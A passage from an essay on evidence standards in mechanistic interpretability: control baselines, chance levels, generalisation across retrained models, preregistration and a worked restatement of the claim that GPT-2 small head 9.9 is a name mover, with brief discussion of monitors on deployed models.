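In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) bases a standard of evidence on that idea. Each positive result needs a control that matches it as closely as possible but contains no information about the variable under test, and only the amount by which the result exceeds the control counts as evidence.

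One experiment shows how much the choice of control matters. Eftekharizadeh gave language models a misleading hint about a multiple-choice answer, then looked for a direction that carried the hint's identity into the model's later explanation. In the strongest case, the direction recovered the hint with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. A result that fails its control counts only as "not established", because the variable might act through an untested route.

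### Testing the level instead of assuming it

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population also carries the computation, and those who find a population-wide pattern should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour. To show what a part does, rather than only that it matters, they should predict which later quantities will change when they disturb it and which will not. They should then check what stays the same across conditions or seeds, and revise the level if necessary.

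Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study training as well as finished models. They point out that anyone who averages over seeds has already decided that seed-specific details are noise. They also cite the Bender Rule, which says that papers on language processing should name the languages they study, because researchers often describe results on English as results on language. A paper that studies only GPT-2 small and draws conclusions about "language models" generalizes in a similar way.

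Some evidence about the level at which a claim holds arrives only after publication, when other groups test other models. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed replications and partial results. Researchers would also use it to debate guidelines, which anyone could revise. The platform would track each claim's assumptions and alert the claim's followers if later work refuted an assumption. One precedent is MIAME, a standard for the minimum information that biologists report about microarray experiments. The proposal needs many active users, which Lan and colleagues say they have not yet gathered.

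### Objections

Some claims concern only one model, such as the one a company has deployed. Trott accepts that generalisation doesn't matter in that case, but says the field mostly aims for general findings. Trott quotes a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, who warned that if mechanisms are not universal, researchers might have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. A paper about one model can still state which new prompts and estimators its claim should hold for, and that the claim does not extend to retrained models.

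Another objection is that automated tools could analyse every new model, which would leave less need to generalise from old ones. Trott replies that a theory of generalisation is itself a measure of scientific progress, because it defines what makes two models alike. Trott adds that researchers would need shared terms to make sense of the automated results.

These replies may not persuade an engineer who only wants to understand the latest model. A better reply is that current tools are not reliable enough for that. Mahale's analyses were also automated, and only 41% of them made the most common claim about a single model. An engineer who ran one such analysis on a new model would not know whether another defensible analysis would reach the opposite conclusion.

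Retraining is expensive, and most developers don't release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints. Trott thinks the problem is even worse, because the available models are not a representative sample of possible models. The question is still important, and researchers can use the Pythia models or OLMo 2 to study it. A single study doesn't have to test every kind of correspondence, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive testing may be too expensive for frontier models. But authors can easily write that they expect a role to recur in retrained models and have not tested it. They can also try new prompts and estimators without retraining.

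Authors might also make claims that are too coarse to be wrong, such as "the middle layers contribute to the task". Mahale's criterion would reward this, because merging categories can never lower the modal share, and a claim with only one category always passes. Stating the chance level exposes such claims, because readers learn little from a claim holding if random circuits satisfy it 90% of the time. Reviewers could also ask for the finest level at which the author expects the claim to hold, and a coarser fallback. If the fine claim fails and the coarse one holds, readers learn something about the right level.

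A fixed pass mark gives authors a reason to adjust the analysis until the result passes. Mahale cites earlier work showing that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can rise without any change in the model's predictions or the explanations. Deciding on the analysis in advance helps. Mahale preregistered the thresholds, and Eftekharizadeh analysed each test set only once. Reporting the score as well as whether it passed also reduces the incentive, since a Jaccard index of 0.79 is hardly different from one of 0.81.

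Lan and colleagues warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour, so they want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. Lin and Liu similarly warn that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. They want reviewers to check that the assumptions are substantive and falsifiable.

### Rewriting the claim about head 9.9

The claim "Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is a name mover" would be more complete if it specified the prompts, the measurement and whether the head is necessary.

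On IOI prompts, head 9.9 of GPT-2 small attends from the end of the sentence to the name that occurs only once and copies it to the output. Of the model's 144 heads, it is among the three whose direct effects most increase the logit difference. In retrained models of the same architecture that do the task well, at least one head in the upper half of the layers should have the same role.

The table gives the conditions for each part. The numerical cut-offs are illustrative, and authors would need to choose theirs before testing.

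| | Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small | The role in retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One attention head | At least one head in layers 6 to 11 |
| Re-tests it should survive | New names and sentence templates; exact path patching and good approximations to it | New model seeds |
| Chance level | 8% for a random head in the last three layers to rank in the top three | 7% per model, if each unrelated head has a 0.1% chance of passing |
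| Refuting result | The head copies the wrong name, or clearly falls out of the top three, on more than one new template in ten | Two of five accurate retrained models have no such head |
| Not claimed | That the model needs this head | The head's number, its exact layer or how many heads share the role |

The first chance level depends on which heads we draw from. A head drawn at random from the whole model would rank in the top three 2.1% of the time (3 in 144). But late heads have the most direct route to the output, so a fairer comparison draws from the 36 heads in the last three layers, which gives 8.3% (3 in 36). The ranking also needs margins of error, because head 9.9 could miss the top three by chance if third place is nearly tied.

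A claim about a role needs a strict test because any of the 72 heads in the upper half of the model could make it true. If each unrelated head had a 1% chance of passing the test, at least one would pass in 52% of models (1 − 0.99⁷²). Lowering the chance to 0.1% per head would reduce this to 7%.

Neither number shows that a head copies the right name, which is the one that occurs once. One could test this with a control similar to Eftekharizadeh's, repeating the measurement with one of the two names picked at random as the target on each prompt. A head that copies both names equally would score the same in both measurements, so only the amount by which the original score exceeds the control score supports the claim.

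The rewritten claim makes some existing results easier to interpret. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference did not fall. This counts against the claim that the model needs head 9.9, but not against the rewritten claim, which is about the head's direct effect and so leaves out any response by later heads.

Stanford's five retrained copies of GPT-2 small could test the second part, though they differ from the original in training text as well as seed, because OpenAI never released its data. The prediction could well fail. He et al. needed five heads to control the answer in one Pythia run, so some models may have no single head that fills the role.

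### One deployed model or all language models

A company that monitors one deployed model needs its monitor to stay accurate on new inputs, but it doesn't need the same head or feature to appear in other training runs. Joshi and colleagues propose equivalence classes that make this more precise. A monitor that separates two kinds of activations with a linear boundary only requires knowing the representation up to an invertible linear map with a constant shift. Steering requires the right subspace, and editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. Joshi and colleagues list the weakest class that works in practice as an open question.

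In the time-of-year example, an analyst whose SAE has features for January, May and September could steer the model towards March by adding the January and May features together. But ablating the January feature would also distort March. Knowing the plane is enough to steer towards a month, but not to edit one month without affecting others.

Whether an edit works also depends on the rest of the model. Deleting head 9.9 would probably not stop GPT-2 small from giving the right answer, because the backup heads would compensate. Anyone editing a model therefore needs evidence that no other part will compensate, across the inputs the deployed model will receive. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits to a model stopped working when users reworded the prompt.

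Some researchers argue that interpretability should be judged by its results on practical tasks, whether or not it explains the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out internal mechanisms that would pass it but fail in deployment. They point to classifiers built on SAE features that failed when the data changed. For a monitor, however, testing on many kinds of new input may rule out such failures with less work than identifying the mechanism.

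General claims become useful to the same company when it replaces its model. It has to rebuild a monitor that reads feature 17,491 of one SAE, but it can use a well-tested claim about a role or a relative depth to help decide where to look in the new model. A general science of language models also depends on general claims. Biderman and colleagues would judge its progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a training run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.
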